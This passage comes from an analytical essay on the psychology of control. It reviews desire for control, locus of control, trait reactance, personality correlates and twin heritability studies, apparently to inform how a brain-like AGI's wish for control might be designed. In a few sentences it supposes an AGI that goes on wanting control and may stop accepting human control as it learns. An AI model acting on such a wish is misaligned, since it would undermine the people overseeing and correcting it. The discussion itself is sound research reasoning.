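The samples may simply have been too small to show whether desire for control mattered differently in the two conditions. Only 12 people refused in the basic condition and 11 in the other, and a result that is significant in one small group but not in another doesn't show that the groups differ. A more complicated explanation is that watching someone else refuse might make it easier for people who don't care much about control to refuse too, but the example barely increased refusals. The abstract's description of the personality findings as "some evidence" seems about right.

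People may also have refused for reasons other than disliking orders. A man was shouting to be let out, and most people would have wanted to stop for his sake. People with more empathic concern, a tendency to feel for others in trouble, showed reluctance sooner but weren't more likely to refuse. Sympathy may have given people a reason to stop, and desire for control may have helped them act on it. In that case, desire for control matters most when someone already has another reason to resist.

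### Beliefs about control

None of these experiments measured how much control people thought they had. The classic measure of that belief is the Internal-External Locus of Control Scale, which Rotter published in 1966. It has 29 pairs of statements, including six filler pairs that disguise its purpose, and people choose the statement they believe more in each pair. One pair is "Many of the unhappy things in people's lives are partly due to bad luck" and "People's misfortunes result from the mistakes they make". Choosing the first adds a point, so higher totals mean a more external locus of control.

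People who make either choice may want a lot of control or very little. Someone may blame bad luck and hate that luck has so much influence, or blame people's mistakes and wish that someone wiser would make the decisions. The pair also concerns people in general, so a woman can think that misfortunes usually follow from mistakes and still regard her own as an exception.

Psychologists have since written more specific questionnaires for this belief. *28 measures of locus of control* (2022) includes separate scales for parents, teachers, prisoners and drivers. The scales are separate because a person might feel responsible for her children's behaviour but powerless over other people's driving.

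Perceived control is closely related to locus of control, but it concerns how much control a person thinks she personally has. In *Perceived Control*, Thompson and Schlehofer describe a seven-item questionnaire for it that includes a statement about often feeling helpless. Carnegie Mellon University's *Spheres of Control Scale, Version I* has separate items for personal achievement and for dealings with others, such as "I find it easy to play an important part in most group situations". In the original validation study, team-sport players scored higher on control over dealings with others, while tennis players scored higher on personal achievement.

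A student who believes that exam marks depend on hard work has an internal locus of control, but if she also believes that she is incapable of working hard, her perceived control over her marks is low. If she is right about herself, she also lacks self-control, the ability to override impulses for the sake of a longer-term aim. The Desirability of Control Scale measures how much people want control, and many people who want to run their own lives have poor self-control.

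Autonomy, as self-determination theory uses the term, is also different from desire for control. In this theory of motivation, developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, everyone has a basic need to act in ways they themselves endorse. People can meet this need even while following instructions. A violinist who admires her conductor may feel entirely autonomous while playing exactly as he asks, though she has given him nearly all the control. The theory is mainly concerned with whether people's circumstances meet this need, and much less with whether some people need autonomy more than others. The Desirability of Control Scale, by contrast, is designed to measure how people differ in their desire for control.

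### Four patients

Four people learn that they have high blood pressure. Ruth buys a monitor, reads about the drugs and is sure that less salt and more exercise will lower it. Samir would like to manage his treatment just as much, but his father and both uncles had the same condition, and he doubts that anything he does will matter. Helen agrees with Ruth about salt and exercise, but would be delighted to have somebody else plan her meals. Pete thinks blood pressure is mostly luck and is happy to leave it to the doctor.

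Ruth and Samir would score high on desire for control. On a questionnaire about control over one's health, Ruth and Helen would score as internal. A researcher who used only that questionnaire would group Ruth with Helen, who wants the opposite treatment.

Now the doctor tells Ruth and Samir to follow a strict diet exactly. Ruth resents this because she was going to choose her own diet. Samir may resent it too, although he doesn't think the diet will do anything. He doubts that he can change his blood pressure, but he is sure that he is free to choose what he eats, and reactance theory requires only that belief in freedom. An external locus of control therefore doesn't rule out reactance.

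Helen follows the diet gladly until she notices that it includes a very salty soup. Pete eats the soup, but Helen rings the clinic to complain because she believes that salt matters. This is instrumental resistance, which comes from her belief about what works.

A few months later, Samir's readings haven't improved. Burger reports that people with a high desire for control are more prone to depression and learned helplessness, so Samir may well stop arguing and do as he is told. He would then look like Pete, though he still strongly wants control.

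Research on obsessive-compulsive disorder suggests that people like Samir are a real group. In *Mediated and direct effects of general control beliefs on obsessive compulsive symptoms*, Moulding, Kyrios and colleagues investigated whether the disorder's symptoms are associated with a high desire for control combined with a low sense of having it. The idea is that someone who checks the front door ten times is trying to gain the control they feel they lack. In an earlier comparison, people with the disorder wanted more control than healthy people did and felt they had less.

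Among 530 Turkish university students, an external locus of control was associated with depression, but it was associated with obsessive-compulsive symptoms, particularly checking, only in students who also had a strong desire to control their thoughts. This supports measuring desire and belief separately, though only indirectly, because wanting to control one's thoughts is narrower than wanting to control one's life.

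Belief in control can also change within minutes. In a 1989 experiment by Sanderson and colleagues, people with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can set off panic. The experimenters told some of them that they could reduce the carbon dioxide by turning a dial whenever a light came on. The dial did nothing, and everyone breathed the same mixture, but those who believed the dial worked reported far fewer symptoms. There is little reason to think that believing they had control made them want it any less.

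### How closely the traits are related

Wanting control and believing one has it are only weakly related, so the distinction matters in practice. In the original validation of the Desirability of Control Scale, scores correlated −.19 with Rotter's scale, which means the two measures shared under 4% of their variation. High scores on Rotter's scale indicate an external locus of control, so the negative correlation means that people who wanted more control were slightly more likely to believe they had it. McCutcheon found a similar correlation of −.21 between desire for control and feelings of powerlessness.

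Burger found a much higher correlation, .46, in another sample, so the true relation is uncertain. Measurement error lowers both correlations. If the desire scale has a reliability of .80 and the locus scale .70, the corrected correlations are about .25 and .61.

Even at the highest of these correlations, many people would be like Samir and Helen, above average on one trait and below average on the other. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, this would be true of about 44% of people at a correlation of .19, about 35% at .46, and nearly 30% at .61.

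Researchers have reported that trait reactance is related to locus of control, but the size of its correlation with desire for control is not well established. Questionnaires for reactance and desire for control both include some form of item about being told what to do. A fair test would leave those items out and check whether people who want to plan ahead, lead others and make their own decisions still score higher on reactance.

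### Genes for a belief

These correlations limit what twin and adoption studies of locus of control can contribute to the argument about AGI. Genes that influence how much control people believe they have might also influence how much they want, but they could just as well affect only the variation in belief that is unrelated to desire for control.

Genes could affect belief in control without affecting desire for control. For example, a child who inherits a good memory might do well in tests, learn that effort improves her results and develop an internal locus of control, partly because of her genes. Her twin brother, who inherits a worse memory, might revise as hard as she does, fail and conclude that exam results depend on luck. Nothing in this example makes either twin more or less willing to be told what to do. To show that the same genes affect both traits, researchers would have to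 measure both in the same twins and test whether one twin's belief in control predicts the other's desire for control.

Reducing a brain-like AGI's belief in control is not a promising approach for a designer either. An AGI that wanted control but believed it had none would be in Samir's position. It might cooperate while that belief lasted, but a system that learns from experience would probably discover eventually that its actions make a difference, and it would still want control just as much.

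## Links with personality, age and sex

If trait reactance is only another name for being disagreeable and quick to anger, there may be no separate dislike of control for an engineer to find. Psychologists have measured both traits for decades, so they can check how much of reactance remains after accounting for them.

### The Big Five

Most personality researchers use five broad traits, known as the Big Five. Agreeable people are trusting, warm and modest, and tend to give way in a dispute. Conscientious people are orderly, dutiful and self-disciplined. People high in neuroticism often feel anxious, sad or angry. Extraverts are sociable, assertive and energetic. People high in openness are imaginative and enjoy art and new ideas.

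Low agreeableness has the clearest link with reactance. Moreira, Inman and Cloninger (2021), in *Reactance and personality*, cite earlier research in which trait reactance correlated −.47 with agreeableness. A study of 231 Russians, *The correlations of reactance to the Big Five personality traits*, found a weaker correlation of −.28. Alex McKay found a correlation of −.36 among 511 undergraduates (*Psychology Student Research Journal*, California State University, San Bernardino).

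McKay used a six-trait alternative to the Big Five called HEXACO. It adds honesty-humility, which is high in people who are sincere and fair and don't feel entitled to special treatment. It also counts anger as part of low agreeableness rather than part of emotionality, the HEXACO trait closest to neuroticism.

| Trait | Research cited by Moreira and colleagues | Russian adults and students | Californian students (HEXACO) |
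|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −.47 | −.28 | −.36 |
| Neuroticism or emotionality | .14 | .32 | −.19 |
| Conscientiousness | – | −.20 | −.28 |
| Openness | .19 | – | .01 |
| Extraversion | – | – | −.20 |
| Honesty-humility | – | – | −.46 |

The correlation in the second row changes sign depending on how the trait is defined. Reactant people score higher on neuroticism, which includes anger, but lower on HEXACO emotionality, which puts anger under another trait and mostly covers fear, worry and attachment to others. Reactant people seem irritable but not especially fearful.

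Reactance correlates positively with some components of extraversion and negatively with others. In a 2005 study by Seemann and colleagues, reactant people were more assertive and keener on excitement, but had fewer positive emotions. The correlation with extraversion as a whole therefore isn't very informative.

The link between reactance and conscientiousness depends on the questionnaire. In *The factorial structure of the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale*, Waris and colleagues found that Finnish parents with high reactance were less conscientious and less agreeable. Seemann and colleagues, who used the Therapeutic Reactance Scale, found no reliable link with conscientiousness.

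The Finnish correlations were stronger than earlier ones, and Waris and colleagues suspect that their very short personality test exaggerated them. The test had two items per trait, and one of the agreeableness items, "critical, quarrelsome", is nearly the same as the reactance item about finding it stimulating to contradict others.

### Whether reactance is more than a bad temper

McKay's data allow a regression, which is a better test than single correlations because it estimates how strongly each trait is related to reactance among people who are alike on the other traits. If reactance were only low agreeableness plus anger, HEXACO agreeableness should account for almost all of it, because that trait includes anger.

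Agreeableness had a standardized weight of −.33, so people one standard deviation higher on it scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on reactance. Honesty-humility had a similar weight, −.34. Openness had a weight of .18, although it was unrelated to reactance on its own. Emotionality (−.14) and conscientiousness (−.11) added a little, and extraversion added nothing.

The regression also included two measures of political attitudes. Its eight predictors together account for about 34% of the differences in reactance, judging by the published weights and correlations. Agreeableness alone accounts for about 13%. McKay's statistical model removes much of the random error from the scores, so the other two thirds can't be mostly noise. They may reflect a specific dislike of being controlled, or merely a habit of answering the Hong items in a certain way.

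The role of honesty-humility fits Brehm's theory rather well. A person who feels entitled to a lot will regard more things as hers to decide, so she could be very reactant without minding each threat more than other people do. This would count against the argument about AGI, because a designer who weakened the dislike of losing a freedom would leave the sense of entitlement unchanged.

Reactant people don't seem to object to hierarchy in general. In McKay's sample, reactance correlated .21 with social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others. The correlation nearly disappeared in the regression, which controlled for the other traits, suggesting that those traits explained it. Reactance was unrelated to right-wing authoritarianism, a tendency to submit to established authorities and conventions, although earlier research had found a negative correlation. McKay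 attributes the lack of a correlation to most students in the sample scoring low on authoritarianism.

McKay removed careless respondents, for instance by including items that told people which answer to choose. Highly reactant students dislike being told what to do, so some may have ignored the instruction on purpose and been removed, though only 51 people were excluded in total. The sample was about 83% women before these exclusions, so the results may not hold equally well for men.

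Waris and colleagues want a future reactance scale to predict behaviour better than agreeableness scores do, but a regression on questionnaire scores alone can't show that it does. One could, for example, give both questionnaires to pacifists and see who resists most when their government introduces conscription. If agreeableness predicted resistance just as well, there would be little reason to keep reactance as a separate trait.

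### Temperament and character in adolescents

Moreira and colleagues studied 1,837 pupils aged 12 to 18 from six schools in northern Portugal. They sorted the pupils into groups with similar combinations of traits and compared the groups, rather than correlating one trait with another. Psychologists call this a person-centred analysis.

The three researchers used a model of personality that one of them, Robert Cloninger, had developed with others. It separates temperament (a person's automatic emotional habits) from character (their goals, values and view of themselves). Temperament has four dimensions: novelty seeking, harm avoidance (being easily frightened off), reward dependence (being sentimental and attached to others) and persistence. The three dimensions of character are self-directedness, cooperativeness and self-transcendence (a sense of belonging to something larger than oneself).

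The pupils fell into five temperament groups.

| Temperament group | Pupils | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Adventurous | 53 | very high novelty seeking; low harm avoidance and persistence |
| Passionate | 79 | high novelty seeking, reward dependence and persistence; very low harm avoidance |
| Disengaged | 872 | fairly high novelty seeking; low persistence and reward dependence |
| Steady | 716 | fairly low novelty seeking; fairly high persistence |
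| Extreme-steady | 117 | very low novelty seeking; very high persistence; high reward dependence |

The adventurous pupils were generally the most reactant and the extreme-steady pupils the least. After allowing for age and sex, temperament group accounted for 16% of the variation in Hong scores. It accounted for 21% on the behavioural half of the Therapeutic Reactance Scale but only 8% on the verbal half. The behavioural half has items such as often doing the opposite of what one is told, while the verbal half has items about questioning authority.

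Groups based on character accounted for less, at 5%, 10% and 3%. Reactance in these pupils was therefore more closely linked to emotional habits than to goals and values, at least as the questionnaire divides them. But in the model, people high in novelty seeking are impulsive and quick-tempered, so some of the overlap between reactance and temperament may again come from anger.

The passionate and disengaged pupils were fairly similar in novelty seeking, yet the passionate pupils were more reactant, especially verbally. The passionate pupils were also more persistent and more attached to others, traits they shared with the least reactant pupils. Moreira and colleagues conclude that the dimensions interact, so that the effect of one depends on the others, and they think simple correlations would miss this.

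The group differences alone don't show that combinations of traits matter. The passionate pupils were also 1.76 standard deviations below average in harm avoidance. If high novelty seeking and low harm avoidance each add to reactance, these pupils would be more reactant than the disengaged pupils even if the two traits didn't interact. To show that combinations matter, Moreira and colleagues would have had to compare their groups with a model that only adds up the seven scores.

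The analysis is more useful for distinguishing verbal from behavioural resistance. Among the seven character groups, "creative" pupils, who scored high on all three dimensions of character, had higher verbal reactance but lower behavioural reactance than "apathetic" pupils, who scored low on all three. A creative sixteen-year-old may be more likely than an apathetic one to argue with a teacher about a rule, and less likely to ignore it.

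The difference in verbal reactance was small, but it fits poorly with Moreira and colleagues' overall conclusion that high trait reactance expresses a maladaptive personality. It's also unclear why willingness to question authority should count as maladaptive. The two halves of the scale correlated only .37 in its original validation, so a total score can obscure which kind of resistance a person prefers.

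Moreira and colleagues combined temperament and character into three broad types. The "emotional-unreliable" type was more reactant on the Hong scale and the behavioural subscale than the "creative-reliable" type. But the three types accounted for only 7% of the variation in Hong scores, less than half as much as the five temperament groups alone, so merging the groups seems to have lost useful information.

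### How the two traits compare

Burger and Cooper described people with a high desire for control as assertive, decisive and active. Descriptions of reactant people are usually less favorable. In 1994, Dowd and colleagues found that people with high reactance were less tolerant and had less self-control and lower well-being. Among therapy clients, Seibel and Dowd found the highest reactance scores in those with borderline or obsessive-compulsive personality disorder. The latter involves a rigid need for order and is different from obsessive-compulsive disorder.

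The contrast between trait reactance and desire for control is plausible, but the two traits overlap. The reactant people in these studies were also more dominant and independent, and Seemann and colleagues found them more assertive, so assertiveness doesn't distinguish the traits. Agreeableness might, since someone can want to plan her own career without enjoying arguments about it.

Researchers know much less about how desire for control relates to the Big Five. Its questionnaire covers leadership, decisiveness and preparation, so one would expect high scorers to be somewhat extraverted and conscientious. This is a guess from the wording of the items, and McCutcheon's failure to find a reliable link with leadership is a reason not to rely on it.

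A high desire for control does not reliably go with good adjustment either. Adjustment probably depends on whether people believe they have the control they want. Ruth, the patient who is sure that diet and exercise will work, has good reason to be cheerful and active, while Samir, who wants control just as much but doubts he has it, may be more prone to depression. The effects of reactance are likely to depend on circumstances too. A reactant employee with a relaxed manager might go for months without a quarrel.

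To compare the two traits directly, researchers could give the same people a Big Five inventory and both questionnaires, with the overlapping items removed. If reactance was linked to low agreeableness and desire for control was not, the evidence for the contrast would be much stronger.

### Age and generation

Reactance appears to be highest in late adolescence. Moreira and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Hong and others in which younger people, especially older adolescents, scored highest. In Moreira and colleagues' own sample, age correlated .14 with the Hong scale and .12 with the Therapeutic Reactance Scale.

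These correlations are small, but the pupils differed in age by only a few years. If reactance rises steadily with age, a correlation of .14 implies that the average 18-year-old scores nearly half a standard deviation higher than the average 12-year-old, or about three and a half points on the Hong scale, which runs from 14 to 70.

Moreira and colleagues attribute the rise partly to adolescents' need to form their own identity, which makes them sensitive to rules. Parenting may also matter. A 2015 study by Van Petegem and others linked controlling parenting to greater proneness to reactance, though such parenting could be a cause of adolescents' defiance, a response to it, or both.

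The evidence for adults is less consistent. Woller, Buboltz and Loveland (2007), in *Psychological reactance*, compared people of different ages, ethnic groups and sexes. According to a Wikiversity chapter, *Motivation and emotion/Book/2017/Reactance* (2017), both younger and older participants scored higher on reactance than middle-aged ones. But the participants were undergraduates, and people who start a degree late in life often do so against advice and may be more independent than others their age.

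None of these studies can separate the effects of age from those of generation. A 2007 survey comparing 20-year-olds with 50-year-olds also compares people born in 1987 with people born in 1957. The younger group might score higher because people become less reactant as they age, or because people born in the 1980s have always been more reactant and will remain so at 50. The Czech study of the Hong scale suggests that younger and older people may also interpret its items differently, which makes their scores harder to compare.

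Studies that follow the same people over time avoid mistaking differences between generations for effects of age. Moreira and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which parents rated their children as more impulsive and rebellious between the ages of 12 and 14. Two other such studies found that conscientiousness, extraversion and openness fall in early adolescence and recover later. A fall in conscientiousness would fit a rise in reactance, but none of these studies measured reactance.

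Researchers can also compare people of the same age in different years, which rules out ageing as an explanation. Twenge, Zhang and Im did this for locus of control in a 2004 meta-analysis, *It's Beyond My Control*. They combined 97 samples of American college students with 41 samples of children, collected between 1960 and 2002. Over that period, scores moved about 0.8 standard deviations towards an external locus of control, so the average college student in 2002 scored as more external than about 80% of those in the early 1960s.

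College students in 2002 were a broader section of the population than those in 1960, which could explain part of the change. This can't easily explain all of the change, because children's scores shifted too, and nearly all American children went to school throughout the period. It is less clear whether the students felt less in control of their own lives, because Rotter's scale also includes items about politics and world affairs. A student who had watched the Vietnam War and Watergate might reasonably have concluded that ordinary citizens have little influence.

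The meta-analysis also cannot show whether people came to want less control or became more reactant. Belief in control and desire for control are only loosely related, so the average of one can change a lot without the other changing, and people who believed they had less control might even have wanted it more.

### Sex differences

Differences between the sexes are small. In Moreira and colleagues' sample, boys and girls had almost the same average on the Hong scale (a correlation of −.01, with negative values meaning that boys scored higher). Boys scored slightly higher on the Therapeutic Reactance Scale (−.05), because of its behavioural items (−.07) rather than its verbal ones (.01).

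A correlation of −.07 corresponds to a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen boy would have a higher behavioural score than a randomly chosen girl about 54% of the time. Even this small difference seems to be related to temperament. Boys made up more than half of the adventurous group, and girls made up about two thirds of the extreme-steady group. Moreira and colleagues found no reliable sex difference in behavioural reactance after adjusting for age and temperament group (p = .70).

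According to the Wikiversity chapter, men in the study by Woller and colleagues had higher total, behavioural and verbal scores, but the chapter doesn't give the size of the differences. The gap may be larger in adults or in Americans, or men may be more willing to describe themselves as difficult.

### Rank order and averages

People's scores on a trait can change with age while their ranking stays the same. Suppose that three people score 55, 45 and 35 on the Hong scale at age 18, and 47, 37 and 27 at age 40. All three have become less reactant, but their order is unchanged. Psychologists call this rank-order stability. They measure it in the same way as test-retest reliability, but over years, and in this example the correlation is 1.

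Roberts and DelVecchio (2000) conducted a meta-analysis of 152 longitudinal studies to estimate the rank-order stability of personality traits in general over a typical interval of nearly seven years. The correlation rose from .31 in childhood to .54 in the college years and .64 at about 30, then levelled off at about .74 after 50. People's positions relative to one another therefore shift a good deal in youth and less later on, but no age group's traits look completely fixed.

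Whether reactance follows this pattern is unknown, because retest studies of it usually last only a few weeks. If it does, the many studies of undergraduates have measured it at an age when people's rankings on the trait are still changing. A student who scores high at 19 would probably still be above average at 26, but many others would have overtaken her.

Changes in the average don't disprove an innate parameter. The three friends might have been born with different settings and all learned since then that most orders aren't worth resisting. Rank-order stability doesn't prove that the parameter is innate either, because circumstances can also be stable. A man who has the same overbearing boss for twenty years may stay reactant for that reason alone. Twin studies can help separate the effects of genes and circumstances, though a trait can be highly heritable within each generation while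 its average changes from one generation to the next.

Genes can't have changed enough between 1960 and 2002 to explain the shift in average locus of control, so a trait's average can move a long way with little genetic change. If desire for control and reactance are as responsive to circumstances, a person's scores depend heavily on their experiences, whatever levels they started with. A brain-like AGI would also go on learning, so starting with low levels of both traits would not guarantee that it accepted control later.

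## Twin and adoption estimates for locus of control

The argument about AGI assumes that the differences between people are partly genetic. Twin research on locus of control can support that premise only indirectly, and its heritability estimates vary a good deal with the questions researchers ask.

### What heritability means

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population at one time, that is associated with genetic differences. If locus of control has a heritability of .30, 30% of the variation in people's scores is associated with genetic differences between them. This does not mean that 30% of any one person's locus of control comes from their genes and 70% from their experiences.

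A trait can depend entirely on genes and still have a heritability near zero. Genes make humans grow two legs, but most people with fewer than two lost a leg through accident or illness, so genetic differences explain very little of the variation in the number of legs. Similarly, everyone could be born with a dislike of being controlled, and trait reactance would still have a heritability of zero if all the differences between people came from experience.

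Heritability also changes with circumstances, so IQ, for example, has no single "true" heritability. *Higher Perceived Life Control Decreases Genetic Variance in Physical Health* (Johnson and Krueger, 2005) cites a study by Turkheimer and colleagues in which genes accounted for most of the differences in IQ among children from well-off families, but hardly any among children from poor ones.

### Identical and fraternal twins

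Identical twins develop from one fertilised egg and have the same genes. Fraternal twins develop from two eggs and share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time, so if identical twins are more alike in a trait than fraternal twins, genes are the obvious explanation.

To estimate heritability, researchers usually divide the variation in a trait into three parts. Additive genetic effects (A) are the effects of gene variants that add together. Shared environment (C) covers influences that make people raised in the same family more alike. Non-shared environment (E) is everything else that makes family members differ, including measurement error. *Twin Study Design*, which explains the method for research on alcoholism, gives parental influence and conditions in the womb as examples of C, and marital problems and job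 loss as examples of E.

Identical twins share all of A and all of C, while fraternal twins share half of A and all of C. If rMZ is the correlation between identical (monozygotic) twins and rDZ the correlation between fraternal (dizygotic) twins, then:

rMZ = A + C

rDZ = ½A + C

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves half of A. Doubling the result gives the whole of it, which is the formula named after the geneticist Douglas Falconer, with h² standing for heritability:

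h² = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

The other two parts follow from the same equations. Shared environment is 2rDZ − rMZ, and non-shared environment is 1 − rMZ.

In *Sense of Control and Voting*, Littvay, Weith and Dawes (2011) used data on 348 identical and 329 same-sex fraternal twin pairs from a national survey of American adults. The twins had rated 12 statements about their sense of control, such as "I can do just about anything I really set my mind to". The correlation was .475 for identical twins, almost exactly twice the .238 for fraternal twins. Falconer's formula therefore gives a heritability of 2(.475 − .238), or about .47. The estimate for shared environment is almost exactly zero, and the estimate for non-shared environment is about .53.

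Most researchers now fit a statistical model to the twins' scores instead of using the formula by hand, because the model also gives margins of error. Littvay and colleagues' model produced the same three figures, with a 95% confidence interval for heritability of .35 to .59.

### The equal-environments assumption

Falconer's formula attributes all the extra similarity of identical twins to genes. This is correct only if the environment makes both kinds of twins equally alike, which researchers call the equal-environments assumption. Critics point out that identical twins have more similar childhoods than fraternal twins. For example, they more often share a bedroom and are dressed in the same clothes by their parents. The formula doubles the difference between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations, so if similar treatment raised the identical-twin correlation by .05, the heritability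 estimate would be .10 too high.

Littvay and colleagues reply that critics of the equal environments assumption never specify which experiences violate it or how. Being dressed alike in childhood, for example, seems unlikely to affect whether an adult believes in luck. Researchers can also measure a suspected experience and correct for it, and Littvay and colleagues knew of no study in which such a correction had confirmed a violation.

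This is a reasonable reply to the point about clothes and bedrooms, but it only covers experiences that researchers have measured. Twins also influence each other as adults. Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026), in *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, studied the earnings of American twins, including the part of a person's pay that depends on which firm employs them. Using standard methods, they found that this part was substantially heritable, but the heritability fell substantially when they excluded pairs who worked at the same firm. The exclusion also removes some very similar pairs whose similarity may have been genetic, so the fall could exaggerate how much twins influence each other. But one twin can help the other get a job, and identical twins may do so more often than fraternal twins.

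Beliefs about control could spread between twins in much the same way. Twin sisters who talk every day will hear each other explain their successes and disappointments, and may come to agree about how much of life is luck. If identical twins talk more than fraternal twins do, some of this agreement will look genetic in an ordinary twin study.

### Twins reared apart and adoptees

Studying twins who grew up in different homes avoids part of the problem. Separated identical twins share their genes but not their upbringing, so the correlation between them directly estimates all genetic effects, without any doubling. If identical twins raised together are more alike than those raised apart, the difference estimates the effect of a shared home.

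In adoption studies, unrelated adopted children who grow up together share a home but no more genes than strangers do, so the correlation between them estimates the effect of shared environment. The correlation between an adopted child and the biological mother who did not raise her estimates half of the additive genetic effect, because they share half their genes. For locus of control, the adoption evidence comes from separated twins.

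The main source is a Swedish project described in *The Swedish Adoption Twin Study of Aging* (Pedersen, McClearn and colleagues, 1991). In 1984 the researchers sent questionnaires to twins from the national twin registry, and both twins replied in 758 pairs. Of these pairs, 351 had grown up apart, but only 99 of those were identical.

The twins classed as reared apart varied in how separate their lives had been. About half of the pairs were separated in their first year, 82% by their fifth birthday, and the rest by their eleventh. Some twins had never met each other, and others had gone to the same school. All of them had shared a womb. Pedersen and colleagues checked whether the degree of separation affected how similar the twins were. For personality, the number of years apart had an effect more often than other measures of separation did, but its effects were small and mainly confined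 to identical twins.

The researchers first sorted twin pairs into identical and fraternal by physical resemblance, then tested the blood of 368 pairs. Sixteen of the 142 pairs classed as identical turned out to be fraternal, and 11 of the 210 classed as fraternal were almost certainly identical. Such mistakes usually lower estimates of heritability because they make the two groups more similar. Correcting them here had little effect, changing the estimated heritability of neuroticism from .31 to .34 and that of extraversion from .42 to .39.

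### An estimate that Falconer's formula gets wrong

Mosing, Pedersen and colleagues (2012), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on the Relationship between Flow Proneness*, ran a much larger study of locus of control with ordinary Swedish twins. They used a survey sent to about 25,000 twins born between 1943 and 1958. About 45% took part, including 3,375 complete pairs aged 51 to 66. They also kept 4,527 people whose twin had not replied, since their data still help to estimate the average and spread of scores.

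The twins completed 12 items from a short version of Rotter's scale. Women chose slightly fewer internal answers than men, averaging 6.54 against 6.83. The correlations between twins did not differ clearly by sex. They were close to .30 for identical twins of both sexes, and between .06 and .12 for the three kinds of fraternal pairs (female, male, and mixed-sex).

If we round the fraternal twins' correlation to .10, Falconer's formula gives a heritability of 2(.30 − .10), or .40. This can't be right, because identical twins share all their genes and would correlate at least .40 if genes accounted for 40% of the variation. The formula for shared environment also gives an impossible value, 2(.10) − .30, or −.10, since a share of the variation cannot be negative.

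The equations fail because fraternal twins are less alike than they would be if genetic effects simply added up. The usual explanation is non-additive genetic effects, which depend on combinations of gene variants. Suppose four rare variants together make a woman more inclined to trust her own efforts, but none has any effect alone. An identical twin would have all four. If the woman inherited each variant from a parent with a single copy, a fraternal twin would have a one-in-two chance of inheriting each and a one-in-sixteen chance of inheriting all four. Effects like this make identical twins more alike but add very little to the similarity between fraternal twins.

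Geneticists often model the simplest kind of non-additive effect, dominance (D), in which the effect of one copy of a gene depends on the other copy. Fraternal twins share a quarter of the variation due to dominance. The equations, now without shared environment, become:

rMZ = A + D = .30

rDZ = ½A + ¼D = .10

The solution is .10 for additive effects and .20 for dominance, but it is very sensitive to the fraternal correlation. If that correlation is .12, additive effects are .18 and dominance is .12, so most of the genetic effect is additive. If it is .06, additive effects would have to be negative. The correlations that Mosing and colleagues found in their fraternal groups vary enough to produce all of these results.

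Mosing and colleagues' statistical model had the same difficulty. They analysed locus of control together with flow proneness (a tendency to become absorbed in demanding tasks) and behavioural inhibition (wariness of new people and situations). The simplest version that fitted the data had dominance effects but no additive effects, and they rejected it as genetically implausible. They instead let the genetic resemblance between fraternal twins take any value from 0 to one half, and estimated only the total of all genetic effects, called broad-sense heritability. For locus of control, the total was .30. This total depends far less on the fraternal twins than the split between additive and dominance effects does, because without shared environment it is essentially the identical-twin correlation.

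However, leaving out shared environment is an assumption. A study of twins who grew up together can't estimate it together with both additive and non-additive genetic effects, because there are more unknowns than correlations. Shared environment raises the fraternal correlation relative to the identical one, and non-additive effects lower it, so each can hide the other. In the extreme case, the fraternal correlation of .10 would come entirely from the twins' shared home, and genes would account for only .20 of the identical-twin correlation instead of .30.

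Unequal environments could produce the same pattern without any non-additive effects. With a purely additive heritability of .20, identical twins should correlate .20 and fraternal twins .10. If closer contact raised the identical-twin correlation by .10, the correlations would be .30 and .10, as in the Swedish data. Pedersen and colleagues compared twins reared together and apart, and concluded that growing up together inflates the similarity of identical twins in personality and that researchers using ordinary twin studies mistake the excess for non-additive genetic variation.

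Measurement error has the opposite effect, because it lowers both correlations. Mosing and colleagues found a heritability of .41 for their full flow questionnaire, compared with .29 to .35 for its shorter and less reliable subscales in an earlier analysis. If the 12 locus items had a reliability of .70, the heritability of the underlying belief would be .30 divided by .70, or about .43, at the lower end of the usual range for personality (.4 to .6).

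### Luck, direction and misfortune

Pedersen, Gatz and three co-workers had studied locus of control in the separated Swedish twins in 1989. They estimated heritability for three subscales separately.

| Subscale | Genetic | Shared childhood home | Non-shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | .00 | .31 | .69 |
| Life direction | .28 | .00 | .72 |
| Misfortunes | .35 | .00 | .65 |

Beliefs about luck showed no genetic influence. Twins resembled each other in these beliefs if they had grown up together, whether or not they were identical. It is remarkable that the childhood home still had an effect in the second half of life, and none of the 25 personality measures in the project showed a larger one. For most of them, the childhood home accounted for 0% to 13% of the variation.

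The childhood home may not explain all of the shared-environment effect on luck scores, because a model in which twins also shared other environments, such as those they encountered as adults, could fit the scores too. Mosing and colleagues found no sign of shared environment in their much larger sample, although at least one of their items is about bad luck. Their single total score could have concealed an effect on a few items, but the luck result needs to be replicated before anyone relies much on it.

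The other two subscales have heritabilities close to the .30 estimated by Mosing and colleagues. Here the best estimate of non-additive effects was zero, so these older data don't support the hint of such effects in the larger study. But the estimates are imprecise because there were so few separated identical pairs.

The Swedish project also suggests that genes could influence these beliefs through experience. Pedersen and colleagues report that genes significantly influenced the life events people can control, but had little or no influence on those they can't. People whose temperament leads them to often change jobs or move may therefore come to feel more in control.

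The twins also described their childhood homes on eight scales, and genes significantly influenced their answers on every scale except how controlling the home had been. If reactance is heritable and reactant people remember their parents as more controlling, genes should have some influence on these memories too. The lack of a significant effect is weak evidence against both being true, because the effect might be too small to detect in this sample.

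### Mastery and perceived control

Psychologists have also run twin studies of closely related beliefs. *The Sociocognitive Origins of Personal Mastery* defines mastery as a general belief about one's ability to manage one's life circumstances, which is much the same as perceived control.

Littvay and colleagues used a questionnaire with four statements measuring personal mastery and eight measuring perceived constraints, such as feeling that other people determine most of what one can do. The heritability was .37 for mastery and .42 for constraints. The mastery scale was less reliable, with an alpha of .70 compared with .86. Dividing each heritability by its scale's alpha gives about .53 and .49, so the beliefs themselves may be about equally heritable.

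The mastery results also show why researchers can't rely on Falconer's formula. Identical twins correlated .384 and fraternal twins .141, so the formula gives a heritability of .49, again higher than the identical twins' correlation. Littvay and colleagues' model included only additive genetic effects and did not allow a negative estimate for shared environment, which kept its heritability estimate at .37.

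Johnson and Krueger got a very different result from the same American survey using different questions. These asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how much control they had "these days" over eight things, including their health, work, finances, marriage and life overall. Among 719 pairs, the correlation was .33 for identical twins and .28 for fraternal twins. By Falconer's formula, genes account for only 10% of the variation and shared environment for 23%.

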